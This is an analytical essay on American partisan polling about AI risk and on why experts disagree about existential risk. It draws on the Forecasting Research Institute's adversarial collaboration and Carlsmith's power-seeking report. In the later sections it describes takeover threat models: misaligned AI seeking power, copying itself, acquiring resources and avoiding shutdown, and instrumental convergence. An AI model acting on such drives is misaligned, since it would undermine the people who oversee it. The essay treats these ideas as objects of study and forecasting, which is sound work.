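The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, with 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The margin on a difference between two halves of a sample is about twice the margin for the whole, or 3.6 points here, so a 7-point lead is very unlikely to be chance. A one-point lead is a tie, which is how Anderson and Bishop (2025) described the previous year's result in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

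Concern about AI rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats between 2023 and 2026, and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in both parties.

Democrats also became more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce jobs, but in this case Republicans' views barely changed. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats told Pew Research Center that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, 68 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats said so.

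No series this good exists for risks to humanity as a whole. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 70 per cent of Donald Trump's 2020 voters thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's (Gizmodo, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*). In October 2026 an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked about a list of possible harms, and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). The two questions differ too much to compare the sizes of the gaps, but the direction of the partisan gap has probably reversed here too.

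Other polls from the autumn of 2026 also found that Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. In ABC News' poll, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

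### How wording changes the answer

ABC's poll found that 33 per cent of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI. A month earlier, Politico had reported that 63 per cent thought AI could destroy humanity one day. It is unlikely that half of the people who were worried stopped worrying within four weeks, or that one of the pollsters was incompetent.

Politico's figure combines everyone who put the risk anywhere from "certain" to "moderate", as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* explains. The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the separate answers by respondents' vote in the 2024 presidential election. The last two rows below add up these answers.

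| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Everyone | Voters on the right | Voters on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17 per cent | 17 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Significant | 20 per cent | 17 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Moderate | 26 per cent | 27 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Significant or higher | 37 per cent | 34 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Moderate or higher | 63 per cent | 61 per cent | 72 per cent |

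Without the "moderate" answers, Politico's total drops to 37 per cent, close to ABC's 33. ABC's figure also combines answers, "high" and "very high", according to *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. So nearly all of the 30-point difference between the headlines comes from which answers each newsroom counted.

*NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) used a third wording and reported that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. "Likely" ought to be a much stricter test than "high risk", because a person can think a 15 per cent chance of extinction very high without thinking extinction likely. Yet the share is only 6 points lower than ABC's. Only 6 per cent of the same voters placed AI among their two most important issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely ranked other issues above AI.

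Jain takes this to mean that almost no one seems too concerned. But many respondents may have ticked "likely" to say that AI is dangerous, rather than to give a forecast. Others may expect extinction in a few centuries, or doubt that their vote could affect it. The number alone doesn't show whether respondents believe extinction is coming or feel a general unease.

Question wording affects the gap between the parties as well as the overall level of concern. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2 per cent of Republicans and 85.2 per cent of Democrats saw AI as a risk to society, and the researchers concluded that AI was still a relatively non-partisan issue. Those figures include everyone who answered "somewhat" or higher, whereas YouGov's 24-point gap is between the shares who chose "very serious".

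A rough calculation shows that a low threshold could explain some of the contrast but not all of it. The calculation assumes that worry follows a bell curve of the same width in each party. For 29 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats to lie above YouGov's threshold, the Democratic curve has to sit about 0.63 standard deviations higher. If the threshold is then lowered until 84 per cent of Republicans are above it, about 95 per cent of Democrats will be too, and the gap shrinks from 24 points to 11. The Wisconsin gap was 1 point, so the rest of the contrast must come from the date, the sample or what people took each question to be about.

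The polls also define "Republican" differently. Pew includes independents who lean Republican, ABC lists independents separately, and Politico grouped respondents by how they had voted two years earlier. These differences matter less than question wording, but they are another reason to compare each poll only with its own earlier rounds.

### The argument from the change of president

The case for party cues, the signals of where a party or its leader stands, rests on four premises:

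1. The gap between the parties reversed between 2023 and 2026.
2. It reversed when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.
3. The parties' leaders were by then sending opposite signals about AI.
4. Nothing else changed that would have moved the two parties in opposite directions.

If all four premises are true, voters took their views from their leaders. Pew's table establishes the reversal beyond reasonable doubt, but the other three premises are less certain.

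The timing roughly fits the idea that the change of president mattered. From 2023 to 2026 the gap swung by 20 points. Four of those came before Pew's survey of August 2024, when Biden was still president, although a change that small could be chance. Ten came between that survey and June 2025, a period that includes the election and Trump's first months in office, and the last six came in the year after. But the series starts in 2021, when Biden had just taken office, so it contains only one change of president. Anything else that happened between August 2024 and June 2025 fits the timing equally well.

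Trump sent clearer signals about AI risk than his party did. ABC News noted that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But in the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws, and Tech Brew (2025) described the Republicans' populist wing as increasingly at odds with the party's Silicon Valley boosters. In September 2026, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders headlined a forum in Washington in favour of stronger controls. Republicans looking to their party for guidance could have found support for either view. By then, AI companies and safety groups were also paying for their own political messages.

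The idea that partisans simply adopt their leader's view does not fit Democrats well. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, a fairly clear signal to his supporters that the technology needed watching, but Democratic concern was 46 per cent in Pew's surveys both that year and the next. Democrats became more worried after Biden left office, which looks more like distrust of his successor than agreement with a leader.

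The pattern within each party is consistent with people taking cues from politicians, because strong liberals and strong conservatives tend to follow politics closely and hear more of what their leaders say. In an April 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 57 per cent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement had a favourable view of AI, against 53 per cent of all Republicans. That difference is small, though, and people at the ends of the political spectrum also have the strongest views about big companies, inequality and regulation, which could have shaped their opinion of AI without any cue from a politician.

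The argument therefore depends on the last premise, that nothing else would have divided the parties. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that people followed cues. This does not establish motivated reasoning, since a voter may honestly treat her party as a good guide on a subject she has no time to study.

### Other explanations for the reversal

New information about AI explains the early part of Pew's series well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. People who receive the same news and interpret it the same way should move in the same direction, as members of both parties did.

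After 2023, Republicans' and Democrats' levels of concern about AI diverged. If both parties were responding to the same news, they must have understood it differently. If they saw different news, that difference needs explaining. Republicans are about as likely as before to expect AI to destroy jobs, so their lower concern does not come from greater optimism about employment. They may mind the losses less when they weigh them against other priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, they were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with China. Among Democrats, expectations about jobs changed along with concern.

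Supporters of the two parties may also have different risks in mind. Pew's question names no specific risks, so respondents think of their own. ABC named each risk, and figures for both parties are available for three of them.

| High risk of | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater economic inequality | 66 per cent | 57 per cent | 36 per cent | 30 |
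| Human extinction | 40 per cent | 34 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 68 per cent | 63 per cent | 55 per cent | 13 |

The gap between the parties is widest on inequality, a subject they argued about long before ChatGPT. If Republicans were mainly repeating the president, the gap should be widest on extinction, the kind of warning he has been dismissing. The three gaps stay in the same order when measured by odds, which is a fairer comparison when few people in either party choose an answer.

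Democrats are also more concerned than Republicans about AI's effect on the environment. About two-thirds of Democrats are now highly concerned, up from about half in 2025, compared with about four in ten Republicans, according to AP-NORC figures reported in Common Dreams. As data centres became a political issue, some Democrats probably started to think of power stations and water supplies when pollsters asked about AI.

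But differences in the risks that polls asked about cannot fully explain why the gap changed direction. Trump's voters were more worried in 2023 even when Reuters and Ipsos asked about a threat to humanity. That is roughly the same risk as extinction, the subject of the more recent question, and the gap still reversed.

Trust in whoever is supposed to control AI is a better guide to people's views of AI risk than political orientation is. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how many people have little or no confidence in the government and in companies.

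| Little or no confidence in | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 per cent | 61 per cent | 54 per cent | 74 per cent |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 per cent | 53 per cent | 59 per cent | 65 per cent |

People can reasonably worry more about a danger when they expect those in charge to handle it badly. In a hypothetical example, a Democrat thinks AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing serious harm if the government does nothing. If she expects the current administration to prevent that harm half of the time, she puts the risk at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. If she expects the next one to prevent it only a quarter of the time, her estimate rises to 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 per cent, even though she has not changed her mind about the technology and no leader has told her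 what to think of it.

The changes since 2024 fit this account in both parties. Among Democrats, lack of confidence in the government rose by 20 points and concern about AI rose by 10. Among Republicans, lack of confidence fell by 9 points and concern fell by 6. The account also explains why Republicans were the more worried party under Biden. The idea that people copy their own leaders does not explain this so easily.

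Explaining partisan differences over AI regulation by trust in regulators raises two difficulties. First, that trust may itself come from party loyalty, in which case partisanship would still be the underlying cause. A voter who trusts any government run by her own side, whatever it does, is not reacting to evidence about regulators. Second, people may disagree about what it means to regulate AI "effectively". A Republican may call regulation effective when it leaves companies free to compete with China, while a Democrat may use the same word for strict rules. Anderson and Bishop found that 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively but only 36 per cent trusted the United States, and Republicans showed the opposite pattern. Those answers would be consistent with disagreement about how strict a good regulator should be, but also with simply liking or disliking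 Trump and Brussels.

In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were equally distrustful of companies, but Democrats are now 12 points more distrustful. This change is harder to explain by the election, which did not change who runs OpenAI or Google. The companies' relations with the White House did change, so a Democrat could distrust them as allies of a president she dislikes, or as firms she thinks he will not restrain.

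Some of the change may come from shifts in who supports the Republican Party. Pollsters sort respondents by the party they support at the time, so the Republicans of 2026 are not exactly the same group as the Republicans of 2023. If people who like technology joined the party and people who fear it left, Republican concern would fall without anyone changing their mind about AI. This is unlikely to account for 10 points in three years, but it could account for a few.

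### What an experiment would have to randomize

To find out whether cues from political figures affect opinions about AI, a researcher has to control who hears them. This can be done without lying to anyone, because prominent figures on the right disagree about AI. The researcher could tell some Republicans, chosen at random, that Trump has called the warnings a hoax, tell others that Bannon wants stronger controls, and mention no political figure to the rest. Random assignment would give the groups the same prior beliefs and the same trust in government on average. If those who heard about Bannon were then more worried than those who heard about Trump, the difference would be due to the cue.

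Such an experiment would need more precautions. The question should name a risk, so that a cue cannot work by changing which risk people think of. The researcher should record each person's party before showing them anything. She would also have to vary who will enforce the rules, separately from the cue, to distinguish the effect of cues from that of trust. Perhaps some participants would be told it will be the present administration, and others an independent body. If Democrats worried less when an independent body was in charge, that would support the trust explanation. She could also vary whether the cue comes before or after the arguments, as Little and Nunnari did, to distinguish loyalty from the honest use of a party as a guide.

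Party cues seem strong enough to explain how far each party has moved on AI. In Little and Nunnari's experiment on ballot propositions, a party endorsement had a 12-point effect, slightly larger than either party's movement on AI in Pew's surveys since 2023. Most participants had probably given the propositions little thought, and if only 6 per cent of voters rank AI among their top two issues, many opinions about it may be just as easy to shift. However, Little and Nunnari measured the effect within minutes, whereas the change in Pew's figures has lasted for more than a year.

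An experiment to test whether a cue affects Republicans and Democrats differently would need a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect on an opinion that divides people evenly, a researcher needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups. To have the same chance of detecting that a cue moves Republicans 5 points more than Democrats, the researcher needs about 3,140 in each of four groups, or more than 12,500 altogether. An ordinary poll of 2,000 people could easily miss a difference of that size.

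The effect of wording is easier to test. A pollster can ask a random half of the sample whether there is a high risk of extinction and the other half whether AI could destroy humanity one day. Comparing the ABC and Politico polls is only a substitute for this experiment, because they also differed in date, method and answer options.

Even a perfect experiment could show that cues can move opinion but not that they caused this reversal. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether their trust, their fears or their knowledge of the party line changed first. Pew regularly surveys a standing panel, so at least some of the data may already exist.

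### Where the parties still agree

Republicans are divided over slowing AI down, so party loyalty alone does not decide their views. Politico conducted its poll from 13 to 15 September, while Trump was publicly rejecting calls for a slowdown. Among voters on the right, 44 per cent wanted to pause AI development, 40 per cent wanted it to continue, and the rest were unsure. On the left, 58 per cent favoured a pause and 28 per cent did not. The share who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity was the same on both sides.

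About 8 in 10 Americans, including most people in both parties, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. It was easy for respondents to agree because the question did not ask what they would give up and hardly anyone wants to lose control of AI.

But Democrats and Republicans also agree on some policy questions. In a survey in February and March 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Seven months later, a Washington Post and ABC poll, as summarised by 聯合新聞網, again found that majorities of both parties wanted more federal regulation. About 60 per cent of people, whatever their party, support limits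 on new data centres, according to Common Dreams. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covered the same poll. People can oppose a data centre near their home without having a view about superintelligence, which may be why the issue unites people who disagree about most other things.

Majorities in both parties also told ABC News that AI posed a high risk of hacking secure computer systems and of eliminating many jobs. Hacking had the highest total, at 73 per cent, and was the only risk on the list that had already occurred in public that summer. Because the companies have admitted the hacking, a president cannot call it a hoax as easily as he can a forecast.

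Republicans and Democrats disagree again when a poll question involves an issue that already divided them. Fox News (2026) found in May that 77 per cent of Republicans and 83 per cent of Democrats wanted the public interest to come first in AI regulation. But about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Americans have long disagreed about international cooperation, so this split may have little to do with how dangerous either party thinks AI is.

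Wanting more regulation of AI is also different from being more afraid of it. In May 2023, Trump's voters were more likely than Biden's to think AI threatened humanity, but less likely to want the federal government to regulate it. In a Fox News poll that Gizmodo reported, 70 per cent of Trump's voters wanted federal regulation, against 82 per cent of Biden's. Most Republicans in that poll doubted that the government was capable of regulating AI.

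### Evidence from other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew's surveys abroad found that 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, according to Tech Brew. In the United States, about half were more concerned than excited. Ipsos also calls the country an outlier for combining low trust with high nervousness.

Australia is a useful comparison because its voters have no American party to follow. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) put that majority at 65 per cent, up 8 points since 2023. Over the same two years, the share who saw a risk of human extinction within two decades rose from 20 to 25 per cent. The Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank, asked a different question and found that 64 per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed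 the benefits.

Australians have moved in the same direction as American Democrats. If that is the usual response to what happened in AI after 2023, we need to explain why Republicans became calmer rather than why Democrats became more concerned. But one other country is weak evidence, and Australia has its own party politics. The two countries also differ by age, with older Australians more sceptical than younger ones, while Americans under 30 are the most likely to call AI bad for society.

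Comparing supporters of governing and opposition parties in several countries would be a better test. If people worry less when they trust whoever is in charge, government supporters should be less worried almost everywhere. If instead Republicans are following what Trump says about AI, the difference should appear mainly in countries whose leaders dismiss the danger, and it should shrink or reverse where the head of government warns about it.

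## Prior commitments and where expert arguments part

Trust in whoever is in charge may explain why some voters worry about AI more than others, but it explains much less of the disagreement among people who have studied the question for years, who are further apart than the parties are. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99 per cent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, believes the chance is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI researchers, contrasts these two estimates, which are popularly called P(doom).

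Part of a gap like that may come from prior commitments. A prior commitment is a standing belief or framework, broader than a prior for any single claim, that determines which arguments look relevant. Someone who believes that the world nearly always changes slowly will want extraordinary support for any story about sudden extinction. Someone who starts from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived may find the same story ordinary. Before looking at any evidence about AI, each already knows what kind of evidence would be interesting. A commitment can therefore affect a person's likelihood ratios as well as their prior.

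### What the arguments turn on

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks experts' arguments about AI risk into parts and compares them to find where the experts disagree. The arguments come from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews, typically two to three hours long, with AI researchers, entrepreneurs and other public figures. The study covers all but two of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, and collects 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. It sorts the premises behind each conclusion into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, the same five kinds of question that divide the camps in the public debate.

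Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each summarised what a guest had said about AI, and a third, GPT-4.1, merged the summaries. DeepSeek and Claude then separately extracted the guest's conclusions and premises from the merged summary, and GPT-4.1 decided on the final version. The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these. Guests stated nearly all their facts and forecasts but left about 40 per cent of their value judgments and definitions unstated, perhaps because they thought them too obvious to mention.

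For existential risk, the models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They classified the two conclusions as inconsistent in 82 per cent of the pairs. They then looked for the premises that clashed, and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement.

When a conversation contains more factual claims, people have more of them to dispute, so the raw share of disagreements about each type of premise means little on its own. Koçak and colleagues compared that share with a base rate, the share expected if people disputed premises in proportion to how often they used them.

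| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1 per cent | 28.6 per cent |
| Forecasts | 25.7 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| Facts | 19.0 per cent | 38.6 per cent |
| Values | 11.1 per cent | 16.6 per cent |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned what will happen or what causes what. Speakers disagreed about current facts only half as often as would be expected from the base rate. A small share of the root disagreements concerned definitions.

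The debate about jobs followed a similar pattern, with forecasts alone making up 47.8 per cent of the roots. But in the companionship debate, about whether AI friends and partners are good for people, values and definitions came up more than expected, although the sample was small and the excess could be chance. Only about a quarter of the opposed pairs in that debate contradicted each other at all, so many of those optimists and pessimists could have agreed with each other without changing their minds.

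One of the pairs, LeCun and Yampolskiy, disagrees about whether superintelligence can be kept safe. LeCun told Fridman that it will arrive gradually, through systems about as smart as a cat, and that engineers will add guardrails as they go. He argued that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them over decades, without first discovering a general principle of safety, and that if some AIs go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that engineers would have to write the most complex software in history and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, even as it rewrote itself, and that a mistake that killed everyone would leave no second chance.

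Both men treat extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, they clash on seven points, which stem from three disagreements. The first is over a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up. The second is over a question of cause, whether good AIs could make a catastrophe recoverable. The third, classed in the analysis as a question of fact, is over whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a danger that allows no second try. The other four clashes, including the one over turbojets versus perpetual motion, follow from the first.

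Some of this dispute may still be a misunderstanding. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable. LeCun could accept that there is no guarantee and keep his conclusion, just as people fly even though nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash. The two conclusions conflict only if Yampolskiy also thinks that a system without a guarantee will probably fail eventually, and his 99 per cent estimate suggests that he does.

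The percentages are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Two doctoral students extracted the arguments from thirty of the summaries on their own, then compared their work with the models'. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented, which is a good result and better than an earlier version of the system achieved. But the students worked from summaries written by the models rather than from the interviews, and they checked only how well the models had extracted arguments, not how they later sorted the clashes into types. That sorting is debatable, because whether an old pattern of countermeasures carries over to AI looks like a question of fact to a reader of history and a question about causes to an engineer. Moving such cases from facts to causes would strengthen the main finding, though.

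The choice of material is a bigger limitation. One host picked all the guests, many of them scientists and engineers, who are likely to argue about mechanisms. The models also compared people who spoke years apart, so an optimist from 2019 may have disagreed with a pessimist from 2025 partly because he had not seen ChatGPT. A podcast also records only the reasons people give, and someone who rationalises fluently will give the same chain of premises as someone who was convinced by it. Koçak and colleagues accept this and make no claim about anyone's motives.

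### Eight weeks of argument

LeCun and Yampolskiy might disagree less if they spent two months trying to understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 less well-known people in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

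Eleven participants were sceptics, of whom two were experts in relevant fields and nine were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The other eleven, who were concerned about AI, were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

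At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, in an earlier and larger tournament, four months of discussion with incentives to share good arguments did not materially move either side.

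The project counted an outcome as a catastrophe only if humanity died out or spent a million years with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy. This strict definition explains little of the gap between the sceptics and the other group, though the sceptics might have doubted only that AI would kill the last few survivors. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the median was 1 per cent among the sceptics and 32 per cent in the other group.

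Misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement either. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the opposing case mostly matched what its opponents had said. A few participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

The participants then looked for cruxes, claims where a person changing their mind would also change their conclusion. They and the researchers proposed about 250, all meant to be settled by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic thought this only 1 per cent likely, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it happened.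 The concerned group thought it 25 per cent likely and would be somewhat less worried if it did not happen. Learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

The two groups were mostly unsure about different things, so answering one group's questions might not change the other group's views. The concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new technologies capable of killing everyone. They also wanted to know whether people would observe AI systems seeking power in practice, because they gave little weight to theory on its own.

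People might agree that an event had happened and still disagree about what it meant for AI risk. The researchers asked about world economic growth above 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, far beyond anything on record. Ten of the 22 participants said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would prove that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought AI that useful would soon be dangerous.

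The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures of 0.12 and 20 per cent suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics spread that risk over centuries, while the concerned group put nearly all of it before 2100. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," though anyone who knew only the headline figures would probably assume that this person dismissed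 the whole subject.

The sceptics' shift of 0.02 points in 80 hours is weak evidence of stubbornness, because their estimates were already too low for them to consistently expect a much larger change. Suppose a consistent forecaster who says 0.1 per cent thinks there is a chance $p$ that she will later say 1 per cent. Her current estimate has to equal the average of her possible later ones, so $p \times 1$ per cent cannot be more than 0.1 per cent, and $p$ cannot be more than one in ten. The concerned participants had more room to move, and they moved further.

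The researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the project does not show how far the average expert would shift. It is also not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end without anyone changing their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer.

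### Counting what must go wrong and what must go right

A concerned participant with the alias Yael gave "Extinction looks conjunctive" as one of the best sceptical arguments, and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as one of the best arguments for concern. An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things to happen. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support opposite conclusions.

Suppose that disaster requires six steps, and that someone gives each a probability of 0.6, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

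$$P(\text{disaster})=0.6^6\approx 0.05$$

Someone else lists six conditions that must all hold for humanity to be safe, and also gives each a probability of 0.6.

$$P(\text{safety})=0.6^6\approx 0.05,\qquad P(\text{disaster})\approx 0.95$$

The first person is mildly pessimistic about every step but ends up with a low probability of disaster, while the second is mildly optimistic about every condition but ends up expecting disaster. Anyone who reasons from a list of steps to disaster assumes that people survive unless every step happens, and anyone who reasons from a list of conditions for safety assumes that they die unless every condition is met. The choice of default outcome is a prior commitment, and neither list includes an argument for it.

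Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains the best-known list of steps by which AI could lead to disaster. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65 per cent |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80 per cent |
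| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40 per cent |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65 per cent |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40 per cent |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, although Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Nate Soares objected to this way of dividing up the question in a 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He argued that a good outcome needs several things to go right together, including the technical work and the conduct of the organisations that build AI, and that failure in any one could be enough for ruin. Herd counts this choice of frame among the biases he thinks compound.

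A reader can check whether the two lists agree by writing both out for the same event. If "safety" means that the disaster does not happen, the chance of disaster from one list and the chance of safety from the other must add up to 100 per cent. In the example they add up to less than 10 per cent, so anyone who accepted all twelve numbers would contradict themselves.

The next step is to find the items on the two lists that contradict each other. A reader who gives 0.6 to "engineers solve alignment in time" cannot also give 0.6 to "engineers fail to solve alignment in time". Other items may not be necessary for disaster. Three independent routes to disaster, each with a 5 per cent chance, would give a total chance of about 14 per cent.

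The later probabilities on a list may also be too low. If four things have already gone badly wrong, people are probably handling AI poorly, which makes a fifth failure more likely. If the probabilities rise from 0.6 through 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 to 0.95, the six steps give 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if every step is 0.6. The result also depends on the number of steps. At 0.6 each, three steps give 22 per cent and twelve give 0.2 per cent. Someone who splits a step in two should raise both probabilities so that they still multiply to the original one, but this is easy to forget. The same corrections apply to the list of conditions for safety, where they make safety more likely.

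Averaging 5 and 95 per cent would be a poor substitute for this work, because the resulting 50 would depend only on how two people had laid out their lists. If the totals still disagree after correction, it is more honest to give a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face for certain and possibly on three others. A person asked how confident they are that a star will come up could reasonably answer one in six, counting only the star they know about. If asked whether one could come up, they might answer four in six. Both answers fit the same knowledge, and a listener who hears only one of them may not realise how much of it reflects ignorance.

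### Tools, agents and strangers

Whether a person sees disaster or survival as the default depends partly on what they think AI is. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied, two-thirds of them academics. Their beliefs clustered around two views of AI. The first is that AI is a controllable tool. On this view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people will always be able to switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and that sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

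Koçak and colleagues found a similar split using another method. The most common pessimistic argument on the podcast was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and some added that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is engineered rather than evolved.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the claim that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. According to the survey's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of it, which does not match the full results. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that communication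 about safety should start by explaining them.

Sceptics may know little about AI safety ideas because they are unconcerned, since people who think AI is a tool have little reason to study how it might escape control. Safety researchers know these ideas because it is their job, and most of those in the sample came from a single fellowship, Field's own. If unfamiliarity explained the sceptics' views, it could also explain the views of the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether learning more changes sceptics' minds. Its sceptics read a long series of essays on the dangers of AI, questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere, and moved by 0.02 points.

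The economist Robin Hanson has a simpler explanation for the two pictures. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, which he wrote after recording conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, he argues that some people "other" AI more than the rest do. People who are partial to their own nation or race tend to think badly of outsiders' motives and exaggerate how alike outsiders are. Hanson thinks people who are partial to humans treat AI the same way. They expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring, and they expect humans to stay much as they are. He asks why anyone should fear being displaced by AI descendants more than by human ones, who will also end up with strange values and take power from their elders.

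Hanson's evidence is that these opinions go together, which he thinks would otherwise be puzzling. Field's clusters confirm that opinions about AI go together, but a single belief about the facts would also explain this. Someone who expects AI minds to be very unlike human ones could fairly naturally conclude, without any tribal feeling, that those minds will be harder to predict and trust. Hanson allows that seeing differences may lead to othering, as well as the reverse.

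The explanation also fits some people badly. Those who see AI as a tool feel no kinship with it, yet they are the least worried. Hanson also writes that people partial to humans tend to put a lower moral value on AI experiences, but in Field's survey, safety researchers agreed most strongly that some AIs, now or in the future, may deserve moral concern for their own sake. They averaged 4.29 on a five-point scale, against 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, so this is weak evidence against Hanson's theory.

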